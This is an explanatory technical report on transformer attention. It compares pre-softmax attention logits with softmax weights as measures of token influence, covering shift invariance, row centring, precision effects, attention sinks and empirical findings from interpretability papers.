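# Pre-softmax attention logits compared with attention weights as a quantitative signal

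## What attention logits and attention weights are

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes an attention logit and an attention weight for every pair of tokens. The logit is a raw score for how well the pair match by a criterion the head has learned, and it can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts the logits into weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each token receiving information.

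Researchers use attention logits and attention weights to judge which earlier words a model drew on, which heads matter and which tokens a system can safely drop from memory. Most use the weights, but in 2025 two research groups argued for using the logits, for rather different reasons. This report compares how well the two measure one token's influence on another.

### One head, step by step

A head reads its input from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at each token position as the running sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream itself does no processing. Layers read from it through a linear map and add their results to it. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often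 works in only 64 or 128.

Take a token i and some token j that comes no later in the text. The head multiplies the residual-stream vector of token i by a learned matrix to get a query, q(i), and multiplies the vector of token j by a second learned matrix to get a key, k(j). It then takes their dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions, and divides by the square root of the head dimension d:

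s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

This is the attention logit. The formula divides by √d because a dot product sums d terms, so its spread tends to grow with d. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, explain that the scaling normalises the variance of the softmax inputs and so stabilises training. Elhage and colleagues leave the divisor out of their formula, and Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *RCSTAT*, define the logit as the unscaled dot product. With a head dimension of 128, the unscaled logit is about 11 times the scaled one, so comparisons of magnitude between papers need to account for the difference. Here, "logit" means the scaled number unless it is preceded by "unscaled".

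A model that generates text from left to right must not let a token draw on its successors. The head enforces this with a causal mask: it adds minus infinity to the logit of every later token and zero to the rest. The softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, l), summed over all tokens l up to i

Masked tokens get a weight of zero, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. The logits for one query form a row, and the softmax normalises each row separately. The logarithm of the sum in the denominator is the row's log-normaliser. If a row holds the logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

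Another learned matrix turns each token's residual-stream vector into a third vector, the value vector v(j). The head's result for token i is the sum of these value vectors, each multiplied by its weight a(i, j). An output matrix maps that result back into the residual stream, where it is added to the results of the other heads. Elhage and colleagues emphasize the clean separation between queries and keys, which determine which tokens the head copies from, and the value and output matrices, which determine what it copies and how it writes it. Logits and weights are computed from the queries and keys, so they don't show what the head copies or how it writes it.

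The term "attention score" is ambiguous. Tarasov and colleagues use it for the number after the softmax, while Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use it for the number before the softmax. "Logits" also refers to a language model's final outputs, one for each word it might output next. These are unrelated to attention logits, except that both go into a softmax.

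### Position, sinks and features

The dot product itself does not encode word order. Some models, such as GPT-2 and OPT, add a learned position vector to each token's embedding at the start. The LLaMA models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The head then takes the dot product of the rotated vectors, so the logit reflects the distance between the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues point out that a logit in such a model therefore carries positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

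An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the sequence, that receives a large weight from most queries regardless of its content. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, encountered one while measuring how the average attention weight falls with distance. The weight fell steeply and then levelled out in every model they tried, except at a distance of 100 tokens, where in LLaMA-3.2-1B it jumped to about 3.7 times its value at distance 5. Their sampling scheme had landed on the start of the sequence at that distance, and they dropped the measurement from the analysis.

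A feature here is a direction in a model's activations that represents a describable property. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For example, Kamath and colleagues work with a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active on names of aunts and uncles.

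### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions predates the interest in logits and began with recurrent networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that learned weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. They found these alternatives by shuffling a trained model's weights and by searching, for each example, for the most different distribution that left the prediction nearly unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation result but objected that the search treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them, and that attention might offer one explanation among several. They also showed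 that some of the tasks were poor tests because learned attention barely improved performance. On a news classification task, a model with its weights frozen at uniform scored 0.960, against 0.964 for learned attention. They then trained a simple network that processed each word without context and used the original model's attention weights. On a task of predicting diabetes from hospital notes, it scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.503 with weights from an adversarially trained model. The adversarial weights also did much worse than the originals on two of the other three datasets, but equally well on the third, which was about anaemia.

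Neither side won the debate. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and later experiments on transformers have given support to each. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) found raw weights worse than random scores at picking out the word that decides a grammatical choice, partly because they ignore the value vectors. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, agree that averaging weights over all heads is unreliable. But when they learned one coefficient per head from the measured effects of deleting parts of the input, the weighted combination identified influential text about as well as methods that repeat such deletions for every new example. In applied work, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats weights over the sentences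 of a legal case as a partial explanation and checks them by removing the sentences with the highest weights. Dangal and Shakya are more pessimistic. They added a constant to the logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, which raised the average weight on those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent, and found mostly null effects on the models' behaviour. However, their models were small, and they confirmed the shift in weight only at short range, not at the longer distances where they report the null effects. Amid these mixed results, some researchers came to suspect the softmax itself, while others wanted to know why a head attends where it does, which is hard to learn from the weights.

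### The case for each number

Mahapatra and colleagues hold the first of these views. They argue that the softmax sharpens attention toward a few dominant tokens and flattens the middle of the range, which hides graded differences in relevance. For example, adding a sink with a logit of 6 to the row from the earlier example gives the sink a weight of 0.97 and leaves the other three tokens with 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002. On a heat map all three would look blank, though their logits are still 2, 1 and 0. Mahapatra and colleagues write both that weights "obscure" this structure and that the softmax ends up "discarding" it, but only "obscure" is accurate for this example, because the ratios among the three weights have not changed.

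Kamath and colleagues turned to logits for a different reason. Their earlier method for tracing a model's computation treated the attention weights as fixed, so on many prompts it missed the part they wanted to explain. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the trace showed the model copying "Sally" from the earlier token, but not why it attended to that token. The logit is easier to analyze because it is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either of the two residual-stream vectors when the other is held fixed. If each vector is a sum of features, the logit is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a query-side feature with a key-side feature. The weight can't be broken down this way because the softmax mixes in every other token in the row. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a logit does not by itself explain the weight, which depends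 on competition between positions.

That competition is also the main argument for using the weights. A head's output depends on its logits only through the weights, so a change to the logits that leaves the weights the same, such as adding the same constant to every logit in a row, cannot affect later layers through that head. A logit on its own also doesn't determine a token's share of attention. The token with a logit of 2 had two thirds of the row's attention without the sink and less than a fiftieth with it. The weight is the exact coefficient on a token's value vector in the head's output, and the logit is an intermediate step in computing it. But the logit looks like the more natural measure of how well a query and a key match, regardless of what else is in the text, provided that its scale and zero point are meaningful, which depends partly on algebra and partly on measurement.

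### Getting at the logits in practice

Researchers probably also favour the weights because they are easier to obtain. In Transformers, a widely used open-source library from Hugging Face, a user can ask for a model's "attentions", which the *Transformers documentation* defines as the weights after the softmax. The library returns one array per layer, with an entry for every head, query and key. It has no matching standard output for the logits.

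Even the weights are becoming harder to get, because fast implementations avoid storing them. The full matrix grows with the square of the text's length. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 query heads each, the weights for a text of 32,768 tokens would fill about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes per number. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention builds this matrix in memory, whereas optimised versions rearrange the arithmetic to reduce memory traffic. FlashAttention-2, for instance, computes attention in small blocks in fast on-chip memory. Such fused kernels run the dot products, the softmax and the weighted sum as one operation, and write neither the logits nor the weights out in full. A user on Hugging Face's forum, in *Help me understand output_attentions*, wanted word-level timestamps from the speech recogniser Whisper and found that this feature requests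 the attention weights, which only the slow, basic implementation would supply.

A researcher who wants logits usually recomputes them. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the internals of models, makes this fairly easy. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.attention*, the library's attention component computes the query-key dot product immediately before the softmax. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes how to save queries and other intermediate activations during a single pass through the model. Computing the logits from the queries and keys then takes a matrix multiplication, a division and a mask, but the details depend on the model. In a rotary model, the queries and keys must be the rotated ones. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys, so each set must be used for four heads. One family of GPT-2 models from Stanford also divides its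 logits by the layer's number for numerical stability, so a plain query-key product increasingly overstates them in deeper layers.

Some fused kernels also return the log-normaliser of each row. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss depends on it because the model builds an attention sink into the softmax. According to Hugging Face's *gpt oss*, PyTorch's built-in attention function cannot run the model because the sink needs access to the full logits, but another implementation, Flex Attention, works around this by using the log-normalisers to correct the result afterwards. The log-normaliser is also useful for analysis, since subtracting it from a recomputed logit and exponentiating the difference gives the weight for that pair of tokens without building the rest of the matrix.

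## What the softmax removes, shown by algebra

The log of an attention weight is its logit minus the row's log-normaliser. Adding the log-normaliser back recovers the logit, but it can't be computed from the weights alone. In exact arithmetic, the softmax removes only this one number per row. Logits therefore add less information than some of their advocates suggest, although rounding can lose more, and a few attention designs change what is removed.

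### Shifting a whole row

Take a query that can see four tokens, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 11.475, so the weights are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Now add a constant c to every logit. Each exponential gains the factor exp c, which cancels:

exp(s(j) + c) / Σ exp(s(l) + c) = exp c · exp s(j) / (exp c · Σ exp s(l)) = exp s(j) / Σ exp s(l)

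The logits 12, 11, 10 and 9 therefore give the same four weights. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) points out that software relies on this textbook fact. Most serious implementations subtract the row's largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, so that no exponential can exceed 1 and overflow. This subtraction removes the original offset before any exponential is computed.

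To see that nothing else goes with it, take the logarithm of a weight:

log a(j) = s(j) − log Σ exp s(l)

The last term is the log-normaliser, which is the same for every token in the row. If two rows have identical weights, their logits can therefore differ only by a constant, which is the difference between their log-normalisers. In the example, the log-normaliser is 2.440 and the log weights are −0.440, −1.440, −2.440 and −3.440, each 2.440 below the original logit. The shifted row has a log-normaliser of 12.440 and the same log weights. A row of n logits has n degrees of freedom, but its weights have only n − 1 because they must sum to 1.

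*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that differences between logits fully determine the attention distribution. The converse also holds, which partly answers the complaint by Mahapatra and colleagues that the softmax flattens graded relevance. In the earlier row with a sink, the three small weights have logarithms of about −4, −5 and −6, exactly as far apart as their logits. Taking logarithms undoes the flattening, which comes from plotting and averaging weights on a linear scale.

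The choice of scale still matters when a method combines values. Weights of 0.5 and 0.0005 have an arithmetic mean of 0.25, but averaging their logarithms and exponentiating gives 0.016. So if a method does better with logits than with weights, the logarithm may explain the improvement, and only a test that includes log weights can show whether the offset also contributes.

### Centring the row

One way to deal with an arbitrary offset is to fix it by a rule. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, subtracts from each logit the mean logit of its row and calls the result the "energy field". Write m for the row mean. The mean of the log weights is then m minus the log-normaliser, and subtracting it from one log weight gives

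log a(j) − mean of log a = (s(j) − log-normaliser) − (m − log-normaliser) = s(j) − m

Subtracting the row mean cancels the log-normaliser, so a row-centred logit equals a mean-centred log weight. In the example, the mean logit is 0.5 and the mean log weight is −1.940. Subtracting each mean from its own row gives the same values: 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The energy field can therefore be computed from the weights alone, although Lee presents it as revealing what the attention probability hides.

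The exponential of the mean log weight is the geometric mean of the weights, here 0.144. The identity therefore implies that a token with a centred logit of 1.5 receives e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the geometric mean of its row. Statisticians call the centred logit a centred log-ratio and use it to analyse compositional data, which are sets of proportions in which only the ratios carry information. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) makes the same connection for any model that ends in a softmax, by treating logit vectors that differ by a constant as one object.

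Centring doesn't free a token from the company it keeps, however. Suppose the query can see a fifth token, with a logit of 4, while every other query and key stays as it was:

| Logit | Weight among four | Weight among five | Row-centred among four | Row-centred among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.112 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.237 | 0.041 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.015 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
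| −1 | 0.032 | 0.006 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| 4 | – | 0.826 | – | 2.8 |

Every old weight falls to about 17 per cent of its former value. The old logits don't move, and neither do the gaps between them. The row-centred logits do move, because the new token raises the row mean from 0.5 to 1.2, and the token with a logit of 1 drops from above the mean to below it. The mean also counts every visible token equally, so in a long row the many tokens that the head all but ignores largely decide where zero lies. (In a real model, inserting a token would also shift positions and alter the residual stream in later layers, so the old logits would change somewhat too.)

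None of this affects the difference between two particular logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) shows what can go wrong without it. The paper compares three rows of weights, each covering a sink and two other tokens: (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). The first two rows split their non-sink attention four to one, and the third reverses that split. Yet the first row has a higher cosine similarity to the third (0.996) than to the second (0.969), because the first and third have the same sink weight. If the analyst drops the sink and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the first row's similarity is 0.47 to the third and 1.00 to the second. The log-ratio of the two non-sink weights is 1.39 in the first two rows and −1.39 in the third, whether or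 not the sink is included.

The problem is common in trained models. Papamichalis and Ruane used three standard measures to judge which of two heads was more like a third in ten pretrained models, and 17 to 47 per cent of the answers changed when they removed the sink. A distance built from log-ratios among the non-sink tokens gives the same answer with or without the sink, by construction. They computed this distance from attention weights and do not claim that the models themselves use log-ratios.

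### A common unit

Subtracting one log weight from another in the same row gives

s(j) − s(l) = log(a(j) / a(l))

A logit difference of 1 therefore means that one token gets e (about 2.72) times the weight of the other. A difference of 0.69 means twice the weight. This holds in any row, head, layer or model that uses the ordinary softmax, so logit differences have a common unit.

Raising one token's logit by b while the others stay fixed multiplies that token's odds, a/(1 − a), by exp b. If the token with a logit of 1 rises to 2, its odds in the four-token row go from 0.31 to 0.84 and its weight from 0.237 to 0.458. In the five-token row, the same rise takes its weight only from 0.041 to 0.104, though its odds grow by the same factor. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) adds a learned number to each token's logits, which acts as a multiplicative gate on that token. Dangal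 and Shakya's experiment on function words worked in the same way. Adding their constant to every token in the row would have left the weights unchanged.

The unit applies only to scaled logits. With a head dimension of 128, an unscaled difference of 1 raises the weight ratio by 9 per cent.

Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the attention weights, whereas adding a constant does not. Doubling the example's logits to 4, 2, 0 and −2 raises the top weight from 0.644 to 0.865. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* describes such a factor as a change in temperature, and notes that when attention becomes extremely sparse, only the order of the logits matters. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) studies "lightning" attention, which multiplies the value vectors by the raw dot products without normalising them.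 There, doubling every dot product and halving every value vector leaves the output unchanged, so the scale of the dot products is arbitrary. Normalised attention doesn't have that freedom, so the softmax fixes the logits' scale even though it removes their zero point. A difference of 1 is still more unusual in some heads than in others, because some heads spread their logits much more widely.

### Signs, zeros and comparisons between rows

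A token's attention weight depends on how its logit compares with the others in its row, so a negative logit does not mean that the head avoids the token. In the example, the token at −1 gets the smallest weight, but in a row of −1, −5, −5 and −5 a token with the same logit would get 95 per cent of the attention. A logit of 5 in one row also does not show a stronger match than a logit of 3 in another, because the two rows may have different offsets. Elhage and colleagues encountered this problem when they tabulated which pairs of words a head matches. They remark that query-key scores "aren't comparable between different query vectors" and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

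The offset has a simple source. The mean of a query's dot products with all the keys is its dot product with the mean key, so

m(i) = q(i) · k̄ / √d

where k̄ is the average key among the tokens that query i can see. Centring a row is the same as subtracting the average key from every key. Lee attributes the baseline to long queries, which are said to have high dot products with all keys, but length alone can't do this. Lengthening a query multiplies its whole row by one factor, which pushes positive logits up and negative ones down. The row mean is large only if the query also points along or against the average key.

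The key bias, a constant vector b that some models add to every key, is an example of an offset with no consequences. It adds q(i) · b / √d to each logit of query i. This amount is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove this and test it on two trained language models, RoBERTa and BART, each in two sizes. They replaced the key bias in every attention module with zeros, ones, tens or random values between −5 and 5, and ran 100 sentences from Wikipedia's article on machine learning. No value in the final layer changed by more than 0.0001, whereas random values in the query bias changed some values in the smaller RoBERTa by more than 10. On a sentiment task, a classifier based on the larger RoBERTa scored 0.9644 both before and after they randomised its key bias, but 0.7007 with a random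 query bias. They also trained GPT-2 from scratch with and without key biases, and the test losses were 2.9251 and 2.9250 respectively.

These edits would have shifted the raw logits of whole rows, and could have turned positive logits negative, without changing the models' behavior. The sign of a raw logit therefore probably doesn't describe what such a head does. This result depends on the position encoding. Namazifar and colleagues used models without rotary encoding. A rotary model normally rotates each key after adding the bias, so the bias contributes a different amount at different distances and no longer cancels.

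The query bias matters because it favours some keys over others. Multiplying out a query and a key that each have a bias gives four terms:

- the match between the two tokens' own vectors
- a term that depends only on the key's token, which comes from the query bias
- a term that depends only on the query's token, which comes from the key bias
- a constant

The softmax removes the last two. If the logits form a grid with one row per query and one column per key, adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the attention weights, but adding one to a column does. Models seem to use these column effects. In *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, the learned per-token numbers came to approximate the average logit of each column, more closely in deeper layers.

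Fitting the training data does not directly constrain the offset. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analyse a single-layer network that learns to copy the previous token. They split its logits into a uniform part, equal for all pairs of tokens, and a part that picks out the previous token. With a softmax, the uniform part has no effect on how well the network fits the data, so only weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters toward zero, acts on it, and its optimal value is zero. Offsets in a large language model need not be uniform or zero, because they depend on the same queries and keys that produce the logit differences, which training does shape. An offset might therefore correlate with something of interest, such as the kind of query, even though it cannot affect the head's attention weights, but whether it does has to be measured.

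### Logits, queries and keys under a change of basis

Using the query and key vectors to avoid the offset in the logits introduces even more arbitrariness, because the vectors can change without changing their dot products. For example, the query (2, 0) and the key (1, 3) have a dot product of 2. If we multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every key by 10, the query becomes (20, 0), the key becomes (0.1, 3), and their dot product is still 2. But the query is now ten times as long, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors has fallen from 0.32 to 0.03.

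Morrow gives the general rule that multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix S, and the key matrix by the transpose of the inverse of S, leaves every logit the same. Any biases must change to match. Henry and colleagues show that, apart from special cases, no other change to the two matrices preserves every logit. In the smallest GPT-2, the freedom to choose S makes 4,096 of a head's 98,304 query and key parameters redundant, or about 4 per cent. The product of the two matrices stays the same whatever S is, so Elhage and colleagues write attention as a single matrix acting on pairs of residual-stream vectors.

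Rotary encoding restricts the allowed changes of basis, because they must leave the logits unchanged at every distance between tokens. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), they can only apply one rotation and one rescaling within each pair of dimensions that the encoding rotates together. For a head dimension of 64, that leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096, which is still enough to make the length of a query or a key arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that scaling a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor preserves the logits exactly but scales the gradients of the query and key matrices in opposite directions. A ranking of heads by the size of those gradients could therefore change even though the model computes the same function.

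Henry and colleagues also prove that the outputs of a single normalised attention layer on all possible inputs determine its query-key product uniquely, provided the layer has no biases and its value matrix is not zero. The outputs therefore determine every raw logit, including its offset. This is consistent with shift invariance. A single row of attention weights doesn't determine the row's offset, but a head without biases can't shift its rows at will, because a token with an all-zero vector must always have a logit of 0.

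However, the proof requires inputs that range over all vectors, and a trained model may never produce one near zero. If every token's vector shares some constant component, the key matrix can use that component as a bias, much as Elhage and colleagues fold biases into the model's parameters by adding a dimension that is always one. Two heads could then have different offsets on every text and still produce identical attention weights. So the theorem gives the logits of a bias-free layer a zero point in principle, but that zero point may not matter for the text the model processes.

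### What rounding changes

Everything so far assumed exact arithmetic. Computers round, and this can harm either number.

Half precision, a common 16-bit format, rounds any weight below about 0.00000003 to zero. A token's weight is that small when its logit is about 17 below the log-normaliser. If a sink with a logit of 20 is added to the four-token row, all four original weights become zero in this format. Their logits are still 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the logits hold information that the weights have lost. The differences can't be recovered from the stored weights because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With 32-bit numbers, a weight becomes zero only when its logit is roughly 90 to 100 below the log-normaliser. Analysts who work with log-ratios must replace the zeros, and Papamichalis and Ruane use one millionth, which sets a floor of −13.8 on the log weight. A replacement ten times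 smaller would lower the floor by 2.3. The choice made no difference to their main comparisons, which they ran on a set of tokens with no zeros to replace.

Large logits can instead lose precision. The bfloat16 format, also 16 bits long, covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4. If the example's offset were 1,000, the logits 1002, 1001, 1000 and 999 would all round to 1000, and the softmax would give each token a quarter of the attention. Subtracting the row's maximum before rounding avoids this, since bfloat16 can represent 0, −1, −2 and −3 exactly. Even at modest offsets, weights can be more accurate than logits. A bfloat16 weight that doesn't round to zero is accurate to about 0.4 per cent, so its logarithm is off by at most about 0.004, while a logit near 12 can be off by 0.03.

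*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) proves that if no logit in a row is off by more than some amount, the absolute changes in the row's weights add up to no more than that amount. For example, if no logit is off by more than 0.03, the changes add up to at most 0.03. The proof also gives a tighter bound, half the gap between the largest and smallest error. This bound is zero when every logit has the same error, as shift invariance requires.

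A tiny change in an attention weight can correspond to an arbitrarily large change in its logit. When a weight falls from one millionth to one trillionth, it changes by less than a millionth, but its logit falls by 13.8 relative to the others. Taking logarithms of the weights therefore recovers large differences among tokens that contribute almost nothing to the head's output. If the aim is to explain that output, a measure that treats all logit differences alike will give those tokens too much importance.

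Rounding also makes shift invariance slightly inexact. Namazifar and colleagues found that the softmaxes of (0.1, 0.2) and (5.1, 5.2) agreed only to about nine decimal places in PyTorch. They attribute the small changes in their experiments to such errors accumulating over many dimensions and layers.

### Designs in which the offset matters

Some attention designs don't have shift invariance. OpenAI's gpt-oss adds one learned number per head, b, to the softmax as if it were the logit of an extra token with no content:

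a(j) = exp s(j) / (exp b + Σ exp s(l))

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1. With b equal to 0, the example's weights become 0.592, 0.218, 0.080 and 0.029, which sum to 0.920. Lowering all four logits by 3 would leave the weights in an ordinary head unchanged, but here it reduces their sum to 0.364. The ratios among the real tokens' weights still depend only on logit differences, while the offset now affects their total.

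If L is the log-normaliser of the real tokens, their total share is

exp L / (exp L + exp b)

Multiplying an ordinary head's output by this fraction gives the right result, so the Flex Attention workaround for gpt-oss needs only the log-normalisers.

The design gives a head's logits a reference point, b, that is the same for every query. A token whose logit equals b receives as much weight as the built-in sink, and s(j) − b is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's weight to the sink's. The softmax removes no information here, either, because b and the weights on the real tokens determine the sink's weight and every logit. An ordinary sink is a poorer reference because its logit changes from query to query.

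Sigmoid attention drops the competition between tokens altogether. It turns each logit into a weight by itself:

a(j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(j)))

With a sigmoid, a logit of 0 always gives a weight of one half, and the example's four logits give 0.881, 0.731, 0.5 and 0.269. Adding a fifth token would not change these weights. The sign of a logit now has a fixed meaning, and logits from different rows can be compared directly. If the design includes a fixed bias inside the sigmoid, the halfway point moves to another known value. Adding 10 to every logit would push all four weights above 0.999 and nearly erase the differences between them.

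In linear attention, which has no softmax, the offset can be useful. Lavie and colleagues study a version that uses the logits divided by the sequence length as weights, so a uniform logit makes the head average over the whole context. Their linear networks learned this averaging first, at around 100 training sequences, and shifted gradually to copying the previous token as the training data grew. The softmax networks averaged from the start, because equal logits give equal weights whatever their value, and switched abruptly to copying at around 300 sequences.

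## Measurements of row offsets, position effects and attention sinks

A row's offset cancels in the softmax, so it has no effect on the attention weights. Finding out what the rest of a logit consists of requires measuring trained models. Measurements suggest that much of it reflects the distance between the two tokens, or all queries' shared preference for one key, and has little to do with how well a particular query matches a particular key.

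### Row-centred logits in sixteen models

Lee surveyed row-centred logits in 16 language models from seven families, including GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen. The models range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters and have 5,888 key-value heads in total, each of which is one set of keys and values that several query heads may share. Lee ran every model on excerpts from five books at five lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, giving 400 measurements. Centring subtracts each row's mean, so the results describe differences within rows and not the size of the offsets.

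In one LLaMA-3.2-1B head, measured on 256 tokens of Dickens, the first token's logit averages about 6.1 above the row mean, and a token's logit with itself averages about 1.5 above it. After exponentiating, the first token typically gets about 446 times the geometric mean of the weights in the row, and the token itself gets about 4.5 times. The difference of 4.6 between the two logits means the first token typically gets about 100 times as much attention as the token gives itself.

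These ratios don't determine the first token's share of the attention. In a row of 256 tokens, a token whose logit is 6.1 above the row's mean can get at most 64 per cent of the attention, and only if all the other logits are equal. In a row of 20 tokens, the limit is 97 per cent.

Lee also shows that a head's dimension limits how its logits can vary. Queries and keys have only d dimensions, so a table of logits for any number of queries and keys has a rank of at most d. The table is therefore a sum of at most d patterns, each of which multiplies one number per query by one number per key. Centring the rows can add one more pattern, so a head of dimension 64 has at most 65 patterns, however long the text.

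A small number of patterns accounts for most of the variation in trained models' attention logits. In three models at 256 tokens, the 20 strongest patterns in the table of logits accounted for 98 per cent of the variance on average. That table includes pairs in which the key comes after the query, which the causal mask hides from the model. For the visible pairs alone, the figure was 92 per cent. Keeping the 20 largest entries in each row captured only 54 per cent, so much of the variation lies outside the few highest scores.

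In a companion paper on five models, Lee found that 2 to 11 patterns captured 90 per cent of the variance in a typical head's logits, while the learned query-key matrix needed 38 to 75. Lee concludes that the text, rather than the weight matrices, makes the logits simple. But a good approximation of the logits can still give poor attention weights, because the softmax magnifies errors on the few tokens that receive most of the attention. When Lee kept 20 patterns and applied the softmax, the approximation moved roughly 9 to 15 per cent of the attention to the wrong tokens in an average row of a typical head, and 26 to 42 per cent in its worst row.

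Lee's main empirical finding is that keys within a head have similar lengths. For each head, Lee divided the squared length of the longest key by the average squared length. The ratio averaged 1.5, which makes the longest key about 22 per cent longer than the root-mean-square length. It was 5 or less in 99.8 per cent of heads at 256 tokens, though one head in OPT-350m reached 26 on longer text. Randomly initialised models also have a ratio of about 1.5, so the similarity exists before training and persists through it.

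Lee proposes tracking the ratio during training, arguing that a high value would reveal a head whose attention is collapsing onto fixed targets. The ratio would miss many such heads because it doesn't depend on the angle between queries and keys. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B is much shorter than the average key. The token still receives most of the attention because the queries point in nearly the same direction as its key. *SinkRouter* (2026) also reports short keys for the special token that marks the start of a text.

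### Distance and absolute position

One can often predict a good part of a logit without looking at the text. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on choosing which tokens to drop from memory, averages each head's queries and keys over a separate set of texts before applying the rotary encoding. It then calculates the logit these averages would produce at each distance between query and key. In the first head of Qwen3-8B, the predicted logits had a correlation of 0.72 with the real ones in a text of about 10,000 tokens. The average correlation over all heads was above 0.5 in each of three model families.

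A prediction with a correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variance within a row, and one with 0.5 accounts for a quarter. The test compared logits only at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each correlation is based on about 14 tokens, many of them close to the query. Correlation does not depend on the row mean, so these figures exclude the offset. The prediction works because a head's queries are very similar before rotation. In about 90 per cent of Qwen3-8B's heads, the length of the average query vector was more than 95 per cent of the average length of the queries.

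*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which nearly all of a head's queries lie along one direction before rotation, and nearly all of its keys also lie along one direction. The logit then depends almost entirely on distance. A high logit in such a head means the token is at a distance that the head scores highly, whatever the token is. This effect of distance differs between tokens in the same row, so the softmax doesn't remove it, and it appears in both the logits and the weights.

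The weights also depend on the query's absolute position, because later queries attend to more tokens. If all the logits are equal, the fifth token gives each visible token a fifth of its attention, and the hundredth gives each a hundredth. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tested for such effects in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. They fitted a free value for every distance between query and key, then added the absolute positions of both and measured how much more variance they explained. The positions explained a further 25 to 31 per cent for the first five queries, but less than 2 per cent after the first 25.

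Ruscio and colleagues then removed the causal mask, so that every softmax summed over the same number of tokens. The average effect fell to between 9 and 35 per cent of its original size. They attribute the part that disappeared to the softmax denominator and the rest to positional information in the residual stream.

This account works only if the measured numbers were weights or their logarithms. The paper defines its regression in terms of logits, and a row's denominator cannot affect the logits that go into it. Removing the mask also changes the vectors that every later layer receives, which could alter the logits by another route. The estimate of what remains depends heavily on the averaging method. For Mistral it is 12 per cent when the paper averages over all heads, but 66 per cent when it averages the ratios for individual layers.

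The softmax formula makes each attention weight depend on the number of tokens in its row, whatever the exact size of the effect. A weight of 0.2 near the start of a text may reflect only the small number of tokens available to the query. A logit doesn't depend on that number, but it includes an offset that may differ between rows.

### Heads with nearly constant denominators

Write L(i) for the log-normaliser of row i. The weights of two pairs of tokens in different rows then satisfy

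log a(i, j) − log a(k, l) = s(i, j) − s(k, l) − (L(i) − L(k))

If two rows have the same log-normaliser, a difference between their logits has the same meaning as a difference within one row. A 10 per cent difference between their softmax denominators would change the comparison by only about 0.1.

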